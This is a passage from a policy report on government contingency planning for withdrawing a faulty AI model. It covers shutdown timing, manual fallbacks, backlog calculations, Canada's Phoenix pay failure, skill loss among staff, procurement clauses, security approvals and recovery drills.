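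### If the deadline had been 24 hours

The agencies could probably have switched Claude off in a day. HHS cut off access for thousands of staff within hours, and operators of a classified network can stop a model within minutes. It is less clear how the agencies would have kept working without Claude the next day.

Many civilian agencies would have managed without Claude. Treasury's programmers and the Secret Service had other models available, and NASA would have lost only two chatbots, one on trial and one not yet launched. State would have had a few difficult days while it moved StateChat and its custom chatbots to another model. People across the government would have lost unsaved work, as they did at HHS.

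The Pentagon would have fared much worse. Stanley expected to need more than a month from 17 March just to start the transition, so users in the Iran operations could have gone without a language model for at least seven weeks. They had other software and had planned operations before Claude existed, but they would have had to relearn older methods during a war.

As a rough estimate, if the Pentagon's systems moved at a steady pace and 90% had moved after 195 days, all of them would have moved after about 217 days, and the average system would have waited about 108 days. That time went to preparation while Claude was still running, but after a 24-hour shutdown the systems would have had no model while they waited.

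The figure for an emergency would almost certainly be lower. The Pentagon used the six months it had, Maven moved early, and officials facing a real danger would have approved temporary replacements sooner. But the calculation assumes that the supplier cooperates, as Amodei had offered to do. After a compromise, the Pentagon might not have been able to trust Anthropic's help, or the company might have been busy with all its other customers.

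A single deadline for every use would therefore have been a poor way to handle a dangerous model. It would make more sense to disable it within 24 hours wherever staff have another tool or can safely wait, and to let a named official exempt the few uses where a sudden stop could lead to deaths. Each exemption would need an end date and people to check the model's output in the meantime. In the Iran operations, analysts could have checked each of Claude's summaries against the original reports, though this would have been slow. If Claude had been shut off completely, they would have had only their older software and what they remembered of how to use it.

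## Fallback: keeping a service running without the model

A fallback keeps the service running without any AI model, as when Pentagon staff did some of Claude's tasks in Excel. An agency needs a fallback even if it has a good substitute model, because the substitute may have the same fault or take days to install.

The forms of fallback below run from the fullest service to the most reduced.

| Form | What the public gets | What the agency needs | Suits |
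|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do the whole task | Normal service | Enough trained people | Emergency calls, child protection |
| Fixed rules decide simple cases, staff do the rest | Fast decisions on simple cases | Tested rules and some trained people | Benefit claims, licence renewals |
| Staff handle urgent cases only | Help for people who can't wait | A way to pick out urgent cases | Passports, housing repairs |
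| Decisions pause, payments continue at the last known amount | Income for people already being paid | A payment system that works without the model | Pensions, payroll |

An ambulance control room needs the first form, with enough people on every shift, because its callers can't wait. Some tools need almost no fallback. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a State Department official's estimate that the StateChat chatbot saves people about two hours a week. That is about 5% of a 40-hour week, so staff can do without it for a while.

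Fixed rules, such as those used in Robodebt, can do as much harm as a faulty model. Rules are safer if they can only award a claim or pass it to a caseworker. For example, a program could award a benefit when someone has one employer, a readable payslip and an income well below the limit. Staff also have to update the program whenever benefit rates change, even in years when nobody uses it.

To handle only urgent cases, an agency has to know which ones are urgent. If it relied on the model to flag them, it needs another way to identify them once the model is withdrawn. It might ask on the claim form whether the person faces eviction or has no money for food.

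Paying the last known amount works well for a pensioner whose circumstances rarely change. It gives nothing to a new claimant, too little to someone whose rent has just gone up, and too much to someone who has found a job.

### Britain's benefits outage of November 2026

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had to run a reduced service after a cyberattack in late November 2026. No AI model is known to have been involved. On the morning of Friday 27 November, the department announced that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution and that regular benefit and pension payments would go out as normal (*Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). It later described the incident as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems (CBS News, *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline*, 2026).

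After a cyber attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), about 2.5 million payments a day were due to continue, but the 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, couldn't reach their online accounts (Inquisitr, *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down*, 2026). The Universal Credit platform came back on 2 December, six days after the attack, while online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down (Semblen, *UK DWP cyber-attack*). The department warned that access to Universal Credit might be intermittent at first (Peters, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, 2026).

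Continuing the payments protected most people from the worst harm, but the charity Citizens Advice had to help the others. Its guide, *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, covers missing payments, backdating new claims, avoiding sanctions (benefit cuts for people who miss a requirement) and reporting changes. An agency can settle most of these points before an outage by promising to backdate every delayed claim, suspend sanctions automatically and accept late reports of changes.

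It is too early to judge how well the fallback worked overall. On 3 December the department told an MP that it hadn't estimated what the incident cost it (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

### How fast a backlog grows

Suppose 150 caseworkers at the benefits agency normally sign the model's 6,000 drafts a day, 40 each. When the agency disables the model, they can prepare claims themselves, but this is slower because they have to read all the evidence and write the decision. If each prepares 15 claims a day, they finish 2,250. The agency would need 400 caseworkers to finish all 6,000.

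The backlog therefore grows by 3,750 claims a day, compared with 6,000 if the agency had no plan for using these caseworkers. After ten working days, 37,500 claims are waiting. Suppose a substitute model then takes over the daily work, and the agency has by then borrowed and trained 100 people from other teams, who together prepare 1,500 extra claims a day. They need another 25 working days to clear the backlog, so a two-week outage disrupts the service for seven weeks.

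In general, if an outage lasts $D$ days, $N$ claims arrive each day, staff can prepare $c$ of them and the agency can later clear $r$ extra claims a day, the recovery takes

$$\frac{D(N-c)}{r}$$

days. In the example, each day of outage adds two and a half days of recovery. The result depends heavily on how many trained people are available at the start:

| Staff available | Claims prepared a day | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear it |
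|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 40 |
| 150 | 2,250 | 37,500 | 25 |
| 300 | 4,500 | 15,000 | 10 |
| 400 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

Fixed rules can replace many of the missing staff. If a simple program can safely award 2,400 of the easiest claims a day, staff have 3,600 left, and the same 150 caseworkers fall behind by 1,350 a day. After ten days, 13,500 claims are waiting, and the agency clears them in nine days. This estimate is a little optimistic, because the claims left for staff are harder and probably take longer.

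The agency also has to decide the order in which to clear the backlog. If it takes claims in order of arrival, the longest wait is a little over six working days, because people who apply after the substitute arrives share the delay. If it handles new claims on the day they arrive and fits the old ones around them, some people who applied during the outage wait five weeks. Managers may prefer the second method because it makes current performance look normal. Order of arrival is fairer, with an exception for people who have no money for food or rent.

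### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government gave up its fallback when it introduced the Phoenix payroll system in 2016, because it had cut the staff who could do the work without it. Phoenix was ordinary software, but an agency might make the same cuts after a successful AI trial.

About 2,000 pay advisers had been using a 40-year-old system to pay 290,000 Canadian public servants. By early 2016, the government had cut about 1,200 of these adviser jobs in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, according to *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. The government expected the whole reform to save about C$70 million a year.

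The plan relied on each adviser doing far more work. Before the reform, an adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected this to rise to 200 at the new centre and then to 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 the department knew that each adviser at the centre could manage only about 150 files, or 69,000 in all. The department had already given the centre 92,000 files, and it went on to transfer another 92,000.

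#### The warnings before the launch

The executives running the project had planned to try Phoenix in one department first, while the old system continued to pay everyone. In June 2015 they cancelled this trial because Phoenix had serious defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch. To save money and time, they had also removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay.

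On 11 February 2016 the advisory firm Gartner delivered a report that recommended starting Phoenix in a few departments with simple pay and running the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The executives didn't consider the recommendations before the launch. By then the recommendations would have been hard to follow. Staff cuts had made delay look riskier than launching, and two weeks earlier the department had told senior officials across the government that it lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system going while it waited.

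The department had a contingency plan for Phoenix, but finished it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix kept running while people fixed the problems. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February and in the other 67 on 21 April.

#### What followed

The department took four months to recognise that the pay problems were serious. At the 46 departments and agencies that used the pay centre, outstanding pay requests rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017, and the number of employees waiting rose from about 36,000 to more than 150,000. About 49,000 of them had waited over a year. In April 2017, 51% of employees had an error in their pay. By the end of June, unresolved overpayments and underpayments across the government totalled more than C$520 million.

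It is hard to tell how much of this came from the missing staff and how much from the software. Outstanding requests at the centre rose from about 42,000 to 96,000 in the year before Phoenix, partly because more departments were sending their files there, but the centre was clearly short of capacity before the software arrived. Even with all their old staff, departments would still have had to deal with a system that couldn't process retroactive pay. The 55 departments and agencies that kept their own advisers would make a good comparison, but the government only began collecting figures on their outstanding requests in spring 2017.

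Statistics Canada kept a fallback by continuing to pay temporary staff on the 2016 census through its existing system rather than Phoenix.

Repairs soon cost more than the cuts had saved. By 2017 the government expected to spend C$540 million over three years on fixing pay problems. It had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people, more than the 1,200 it had cut. CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025) reports a total of at least C$3.5 billion since 2017, equal to 50 years of the expected savings. PIPSC's *Ten years after Phoenix* gives a total of nearly C$5 billion. PIPSC is a public servants' union and has an interest in a high figure, while the lower total may include some ordinary running costs.

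#### Where the replacement stands

Ten years after the launch, the government is still working through the backlog. In September 2025 it stood at more than 233,000 transactions affecting over 133,000 employees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). Public Services and Procurement Canada, which counts differently, reported in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) that 206,000 transactions were waiting in March 2026, 92,000 of them more than a year old.

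In the four weeks to 25 March, the pay centre received 94,000 transactions and processed 104,000, so about nine-tenths of its work was needed just to keep pace with new arrivals. Most new transactions are processed on time because the department prioritises them, but some older ones have waited more than six years. A benefits agency that always put new claims first could end up with similar delays for its older ones.

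The centre also has little fallback of its own. Software completed 25,000 of those 104,000 transactions. If the centre lost this automation and staff kept working at the same pace, the backlog would grow by about 15,000 a month instead of shrinking by 10,000. Part of this automation is an AI assistant that does routine tasks for pay advisers, who still review and approve each case.

The government has chosen a commercial system, Dayforce, to replace Phoenix, at an estimated cost of more than C$4.2 billion, not including what departments will spend on the move. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, last updated in August 2026, reports that the department began testing with real employee data in June and aims to move the first three organisations in 2027. The department will run pay in both systems at once and compare the results, much as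 Gartner recommended in 2016.

The department is again under pressure to drop the old system early. In January 2026 it brought the end date forward by three years, to March 2031, partly to limit the cost and complexity of running two systems. The *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada* (2026) warned that this leaves much less time to fix existing errors and prepare departments. Cutting parallel running short to save money is reasonable once the new system, Dayforce, has proved itself, but in early 2026 it hadn't yet paid anyone in these departments.

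### Do people keep the skill?

The 150 caseworkers can take over from the model only if they still know how to prepare a claim. After two years of signing the model's drafts, some may have forgotten the unusual rules, and newer caseworkers may never have learned them.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel during examinations. Doctors then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

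Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it can't prove that the AI caused the decline. Something else may have changed over the same months. The doctors also did more examinations in the later period, nearly 1,400 including those with AI, compared with about 800 before. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so tiredness or a habit of waiting for the AI's signal may explain part of the fall.

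New staff may not learn to do the work without the model. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The experiment covered a single short task and measured learning rather than forgetting. But a caseworker who joins after the model is deployed is in a similar position, because they have its drafts from the first day.

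There appears to be no comparable study of benefits caseworkers. Phoenix provides some indirect evidence from similar office work. Advisers at the new centre in Miramichi managed 150 files each, compared with 184 for their predecessors. The auditors attributed the difference largely to a lack of training and experience, since many experienced advisers hadn't moved to the new centre. The skill was therefore lost through staff departures rather than lack of practice.

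If lack of practice slowed the benefits agency's caseworkers by a similar amount, from 15 claims a day to 12, the backlog after ten days would be 42,000 claims instead of 37,500. They would probably also make more mistakes, which are harder to see than a backlog and would cost more to fix.

The agency already has ten people recheck 200 of the model's decisions each day, and it can use this work to give its caseworkers practice. If they work from the original evidence without seeing the model's draft, they practise most of what a claim requires, and the rechecks are more reliable. If all 150 caseworkers took turns, each would get a day of practice every three weeks. The agency should include some unusual claims, because people forget the rules for those first.

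### When the staff have already gone

Some agencies may no longer have enough people even to review what AI does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will reported that Rojas blamed cutbacks in resources and contract support.

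Rojas would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and a minimal role, and if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and monitored them continuously. This was one official's view, mainly about IT work, and others disagree. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop.

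Tight limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from a fault, but they don't help an agency carry on without the agent. Reviewing usually takes less time than doing the work; at the benefits agency, a caseworker can sign 40 drafts in the time it takes to prepare 15 claims. If the agency can't afford 150 reviewers, it can't find the 400 people needed to replace the model. Rojas's conditions may be enough for an agent that sorts security alerts, but when an agent decides who gets a benefit, cutting the reviewers also removes the people who would run the service after a withdrawal.

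An agency that cuts posts because of AI can at least record this loss. Before each cut, it should recalculate the backlog that would build up over ten days without the model. If the 150 reviewers left, that backlog would be 60,000 instead of 37,500. A senior official would then have to accept the new figure in writing, which is harder than accepting a saving.

### Does spare capacity waste money?

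To prepare all 6,000 claims by hand from the first day without the model, the agency would need 250 permanent staff on top of its 150 caseworkers. At $80,000 each, the additional staff would cost $20 million a year. A finance director could reasonably object that paying people to wait for a failure cancels the staff savings the agency bought the model to achieve, and for this kind of fallback the objection is largely right.

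Suppose the agency loses its model for ten working days once every five years. With only the 150 caseworkers, the delays would add up to about 656,000 working days across all claimants. Four in five claims lead to awards, so about 525,000 of those days would be spent waiting for money that claimants are owed. Over five years, the permanent reserve would cost $100 million, or about $190 for each day of late payment it prevents, which is probably more than most claimants receive per day.

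Training people who normally do something else is much cheaper. The agency could train 150 members of its debt recovery team to prepare claims, and have each spend one working day in 20 on claims to stay in practice. In an outage, the agency would move them to claims and pause debt recovery, since the pause would do the public little harm. Having the 150 existing caseworkers also practice preparing claims one day in 20 would slow their normal work enough to require only about five more staff, or fewer if the daily rechecks count as practice.

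| Measure | Cost a year | Days of late payment avoided per outage | Cost per day avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 permanent spare staff | $20 million | 525,000 | $190 |
| 150 debt recovery staff trained to move over | $600,000 | 405,000 | $7 |
| Practice for the 150 caseworkers | $400,000 | 113,000 | $18 |

The last row assumes that practice keeps caseworkers at 15 claims a day instead of 12. The figures are invented, and they leave out initial training and the revenue the agency collects late while debt recovery is paused. But the permanent reserve costs so much more than the other two measures that moderate changes to the figures wouldn't alter the order. If outages came every year instead of every five years, the reserve would still cost about $38 for each day of late payment avoided.

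Phoenix is a strong warning against cutting the fallback too early, but it is a poor guide to the damage from an ordinary outage, because its problems have lasted ten years and the government had nothing to switch back to. An agency that expects to replace its model within two weeks shouldn't plan for a disaster on that scale, but it should keep enough of its old staff until the new system has handled a full year's work, including the annual change in benefit rates.

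A reduced service is often better when an outage is short and most people can safely wait, or when the agency can pay first and check later. Suppose the benefits agency gives a single provisional payment of $300 to everyone in the backlog of 37,500. About 7,500 of them aren't entitled to anything, so the agency risks losing $2.25 million, some of which it could recover. The other 30,000 get some money straight away. The department running Phoenix similarly gave emergency salary advances to public servants with pay problems.

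Provisional payments carry their own risks. Fraudsters will apply once they hear that the agency is paying without full checks, so it still needs to confirm each person's identity and limit them to one payment. The agency may also need a change in the law to pay people before deciding their claims. Some claimants will spend the money and later have to repay it, which could leave them worse off than a short delay would have.

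Small agencies can often manage the fullest form of fallback. An agency that handles 100 claims a day with a model needs only seven trained people to prepare them all by hand. If it has three caseworkers signing the model's drafts, it has to find four more, perhaps from a neighbouring agency that applies the same rules. It would need to rehearse the switch to manual work once or twice a year, mainly to make sure the borrowed staff can still log in.

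## Contracts, security approvals and drills

The benefits agency can borrow caseworkers within a week or two of losing its model, but other preparations take longer. To stop the model on a Monday afternoon and replace it by Wednesday, the agency needs a contract that lets it stop without a payment dispute, official approval to send claimants' data to another model, and staff who have rehearsed the switch. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly, but such a plan won't work without these arrangements.

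### Terms for stopping and leaving

A US agency can nearly always stop using something it buys. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience. It then pays for the work done so far, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. A contracting officer can also order a supplier to stop work for up to 90 days, though the supplier may claim its extra costs.

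How the agency pays may affect its behaviour more than the wording of these rights does. If it pays for each request, the charges stop when the requests stop. If it has paid $2 million in advance for a year and stops using the model after three months, it loses $1.5 million of service, and a manager who knows this may hesitate to withdraw the model. The contract should therefore suspend fees whenever the model is suspended.

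*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out OMB's rules for buying AI, known as M-25-22. Agencies must include contract terms that keep a change of supplier affordable, such as knowledge transfer and portable data and models. OMB encourages but doesn't require agencies to make suppliers return to the previous version when a new one falls below the agreed standard, and suggests that they consider asking for notice of new features. The advice on closing a contract begins when an agency decides not to extend it, so it suits an orderly ending better than an emergency. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it doesn't cover the Pentagon's classified use of Claude.

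Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), tells agencies to include a term in new contracts for large language models that charges decommissioning costs to the supplier if the agency terminates because the supplier broke the contract and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order is mainly about two principles, that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's instructions for carrying it out, in Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), don't mention decommissioning costs, but they tell agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material", which makes it easier to terminate a supplier that refuses to correct a breach. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

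A model that misreads payslips might count as untruthful, but the agency would have to argue that it does. If someone steals the agency's access key, or the developer retires the model, the agency would probably have to pay for the removal.

GSA's AI clause is the most detailed of the US rules. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with performance issues. It also overrides a supplier's terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

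European agencies can use voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which a procurement network supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems turns many of the AI Act's duties into contract terms, so an agency can impose them on a supplier now, although the law itself won't apply to benefits decisions until December 2027. But the clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so they don't specify who pays for removing a model.

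The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. It gives customers of cloud services, which probably include hosted AI models, the right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to help with the move while keeping the service running, and the customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. These periods are far too long for an emergency, but an agency can stop sending requests to the model on the first day and use the time to retrieve its records.

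| Rule | Stopping | Notice of changes | Data | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | No emergency term | Suggested for new features | Portability terms required | Not settled |
| Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Termination if the supplier won't correct a breach | Updated disclosures suggested | No term | Supplier pays after an uncorrected breach |
| GSA clause | At any time | Within 7 days of a harmful change | Export in open formats (June draft) | Supplier pays up to 25% of the order |
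| EU model clauses | Left to the main contract | Supplier reports and corrects faults | Supplier hands over data sets | Left to the main contract |
| EU Data Act | No emergency term | No term on model changes | At least 30 days to retrieve it | No switching fees from January 2027 |

#### Notice

GSA's June draft required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model, and to provide access to the successor in the meantime (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final clause also combines notice with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Thirty days is enough for the benefits agency to run its 1,000 test claims through a new model if staff have already written them.

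Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or the quality of its answers. If a bad update causes 120 extra wrong decisions each working day, about 600 people could be affected before the notice arrives. The June draft also required immediate notice of emergency changes. An agency whose model decides claims should also ask for immediate notice when the supplier finds a serious fault.

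#### Data and logs

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the clause's June text, which would have required suppliers to export the agency's data, including its interaction history and knowledge bases, in open or standard formats at no extra cost. The coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, asked that ordinary export tools be enough and that suppliers be allowed to charge for anything more. Its request seems reasonable if agency staff can read the export without the supplier's software.

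That draft also required the supplier to permanently delete all government data, including backups, at the end of a contract unless the contracting officer directed otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but after a fault it would also destroy the supplier's record of which claims the faulty model had handled. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but a bad update may not count as one. The agency should have a written preservation order ready to send with any notice of suspension.

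Under the March draft, the government would own any model that a supplier had further trained for it. Letson and colleagues note that the June draft excused suppliers from disclosing model weights, so an agency could own an adapted model but be unable to run it anywhere else.

#### Help and costs

A long-standing federal clause for vital services can require a contractor to help its successor, at the government's expense, for up to 90 days after the contract expires. At the benefits agency, the most valuable help would come from the integrator's staff who wrote the prompts. If someone has compromised the system, those staff should answer questions and hand over documents but no longer have access to it.

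GSA twice revised its terms on who pays for removal. The March draft made the supplier liable for all reasonable decommissioning costs if the agency terminated the contract over the two principles. The June draft added a cap but left the percentage blank, and it gave the supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final cap is 25% of the affected order.

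Suppose removing the claims model takes 1,000 staff-days, which costs about $360,000. On a $2 million order, the cap is $500,000, so the supplier could owe the full amount. But an agency that terminates on the first day may lose its claim, because the executive order gives the supplier time to fix the problem. It is better to suspend the model at once, send written notice the same day and decide about termination later.

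### When the supplier wants to stop

Developers need to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, so an agency shouldn't ask for a contract that prevents it. Some withdrawals are also outside a developer's control. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, an agency would have had little chance of winning a claim for breach, because federal contracts normally excuse a supplier whose failure results from a government act.

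The contract can still specify what the supplier owes the agency on that day. Fees should stop, the agency should keep access to its logs, and the supplier should say whether the problem is a fault, an attack or a legal order, because the agency's next steps depend on which it is.

Restrictions are harder to settle than shutdowns. The June draft barred models from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though suppliers didn't have to retrain a model to comply. The government's motive is understandable after its dispute with Anthropic, and a benefits agency doesn't want a model that suddenly refuses to read medical evidence. But a broad ban could discourage a supplier from adding a filter after someone finds a way to misuse the model. A better term would let the supplier add urgent safety restrictions immediately if it reports them the same day, but require several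 months' notice before it withdraws a lawful use for other reasons.

#### Nearly free models

Introductory offers weaken some of these protections. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for a dollar per agency, Anthropic did the same with Claude, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. If GSA's cap applied to a one-dollar order, the supplier would owe at most 25 cents towards the cost of removal.

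A low price also makes it easy to adopt a model without planning how to remove it, as agencies probably did with Claude. OMB suggests that agencies favour suppliers that don't use exclusive discounts or other pricing that encourages agencies to concentrate their spending on one company. Offering a model for a dollar probably has a similar effect.

Agencies shouldn't necessarily refuse a discounted first year, because it lets them find out cheaply whether a tool is useful. But they should first estimate what the model will cost at full price and what it would cost to remove. GSA could also set a minimum liability in dollars, so that a low price doesn't leave agencies unprotected.

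### Approving a spare in advance

M-25-22 requires an agency official to authorise an AI system before the agency deploys it, if the agency or a contractor operates it as an information system. An agency could use an untested substitute at some risk, but its staff can't lawfully send claimants' records to an unapproved one, however well it performs. The lack of an approved substitute delayed the Pentagon by months when it replaced Claude on classified networks.

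For cloud services, much of the security evidence comes through FedRAMP. Under its traditional process, a provider documents how it meets a standard set of security controls (more than 300 for a moderate-risk service). An independent assessor tests the controls, and a sponsoring agency reviews the results and authorises the service. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, but each must still decide for itself whether to accept the risk.

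This process often took more than a year. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new route, 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and doesn't require a sponsoring agency. It piloted 20x with low-risk services, then with moderate-risk ones. In August 2025 it began prioritizing AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP also began letting providers make many large changes after notifying agencies, instead of waiting for approval as before, so a provider can probably add a new model to an approved platform sooner. In January 2026 it consulted on opening the older route to services without a sponsor and on making security documents machine-readable.

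These reforms shorten the wait for a new service, but the agency must still decide whether to approve it. FedRAMP assesses how a service protects data, not whether a model answers correctly, so a poisoned model could run on a fully approved cloud.

The benefits agency can get its spare model approved by including both models in the authorisation for the claims application. The security plan would show where claimants' data goes with each model, and the official would accept the risks of both before either is needed. The agency should complete OMB's impact assessment and pre-launch tests for the second model at the same time, because they are separate from the security decision. It also needs an open order with the second supplier, with funding and capacity committed.

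The easiest spare to approve is another model on the cloud platform that the agency already uses. It can replace a faulty model, but it doesn't help if the platform fails or attackers get into it. A spare on a second cloud covers those cases too, but it needs another security review. For a small agency, a spare on the same platform is probably enough if staff can run the service by hand for a few days.

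An approval also goes out of date. If the agency approves a model as its spare in January and the developer retires that model in August, the agency has no spare in September unless someone has approved the successor. The supplier's retirement notices should go to whoever is responsible for the spare, as well as to the team that uses the main model.

### Setting a recovery-time target

A recovery-time target is the longest an agency plans to leave a system unavailable after it fails. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) calls it the recovery time objective and distinguishes it from the maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption to the whole service that its owner will accept. The target has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because work remains after the system comes back.

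Suppose the benefits agency decides that its service must be back to normal within ten working days. With its 150 caseworkers preparing claims by hand, each day of outage adds two and a half days of recovery, so for an outage of $D$ days the condition

$$D + 2.5D \leq 10$$

gives a limit of about 2.9 days. A target of two days leaves some room for error. An agency that set the target at ten days, because it could tolerate ten days of disruption, would need 35 to get back to normal.

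This calculation belongs to the second of NIST's seven steps, an analysis of which services depend on the system and how long each can go without it. In the first step, the agency adopts a policy that states who is responsible. After the analysis, it takes measures to prevent failures, chooses a recovery strategy and writes the plan. The last two steps are testing the plan and training staff, then keeping the plan up to date.

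NIST adjusts the tests to what is at stake. A low-impact system needs only a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. A moderate-impact system needs a functional exercise, in which people carry out parts of the recovery, and a high-impact system needs a full-scale one. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who holds a program key, but it won't reveal faults such as the key having expired.

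### Do agencies test their plans?

The clearest figures come from OMB's old reports to Congress, in which the share of federal systems with a tested contingency plan rose from 35% in 2002 to 92% in 2008. Agencies reported these numbers themselves, and the numbers didn't measure how demanding the tests were, so a short meeting could have counted as much as a real recovery.

More recent audits look at quality and are less encouraging. In *Management of Cyber Security Incidents* (2024), the Australian National Audit Office concluded that neither Services Australia, which now pays the country's welfare benefits, nor the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC was well placed to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery after a significant cyber incident. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that independent reviews of 58 critical government systems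 had found significant gaps, with response planning among the weak areas.

None of these audits was about withdrawing an AI model, and there appears to be no public count of agencies that have rehearsed it. Probably few have, since many agencies have only recently begun to depend on these models and conventional recovery plans are designed to restore a system as soon as possible. When a model is faulty, staff instead have to keep it off and run the service some other way.

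### A drill for the benefits agency

The exercise team invents 14 wrongly refused claims and slips them into the 200 decisions that ten caseworkers recheck that day. The agency's trigger requires the duty manager to disable the model within an hour of staff finding seven errors.

| Step | Clock | Complete when | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 hours from the start of checking | Staff have reported seven errors | Rechecks are too lenient, or nobody keeps a running count |
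| Decide | 30 minutes from the seventh error | The duty manager orders a stop | The manager is absent, wants more data or asks for permission |
| Disable | 30 minutes from the order | Test requests fail by every known route and staff hold unsigned drafts | The agency has missed a route, or only the integrator can cancel the key |
| Switch | 2 working days from the stop | The substitute handles 6,000 claims a day and meets the pass marks | The spare lacks approval, capacity or a working connection |
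| Inform | 1 hour from the order for staff and suppliers, the next working day for claimants | The right people have a correct message | Contact lists are old, or nobody has approved the wording |

The caseworkers check at a steady pace, so after four hours they should have seen about seven of the 14 planted errors. If the team's count at the end of the day shows that they caught only nine, they missed more than a third, and the agency's error counts are too low on ordinary days as well. The planted fault is much larger than most real ones, which might take days to show up in the sample. This part of the drill therefore tests how well the caseworkers check, and the agency has to calculate the sample size separately.

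If every step up to disabling meets its target, stopping the model takes five hours. In a real emergency, the model would write 3,750 drafts in that time. Because caseworkers wait four hours before signing, only about 750 of those drafts would go out as decisions if staff hold the rest promptly.

A slow decision is the most important failure for a drill to find, because better software won't fix it. If the duty manager spends two hours telephoning superiors before ordering a stop, people aren't following the agency's written trigger. Ordering a stop is easy for managers who know it is a drill, so after one or two announced drills the agency should hold one without telling the duty manager. A senior official has to know about it and be able to call it off if something else goes wrong that day.

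The first rehearsals can run on a copy of the application. Later ones should cut off the live model for perhaps an hour at a quiet time of year. If the substitute failed during that hour, caseworkers would fall about 470 claims behind, a backlog that borrowed staff could clear in less than half a day. A full switch can follow once the short one works.

The drill should also test the contract. On the same day, the agency can ask the supplier for a week of the agency's logs and try to load them into another system. It can also call the integrator's emergency number to see who answers. Suppliers may not cooperate unless the contract requires them to take part. Preferably, it would require this once or twice a year at a fixed price.

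### Can a small agency get these terms?

A county benefits office that spends $40,000 a year on a model can't expect a large developer to rewrite its contract. Even sizeable contractors struggle to get different terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that the main developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms, and that a contractor often learns of a change to a model only when the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but OMB also accepts in M-26-04 that what an agency can obtain through a reseller depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

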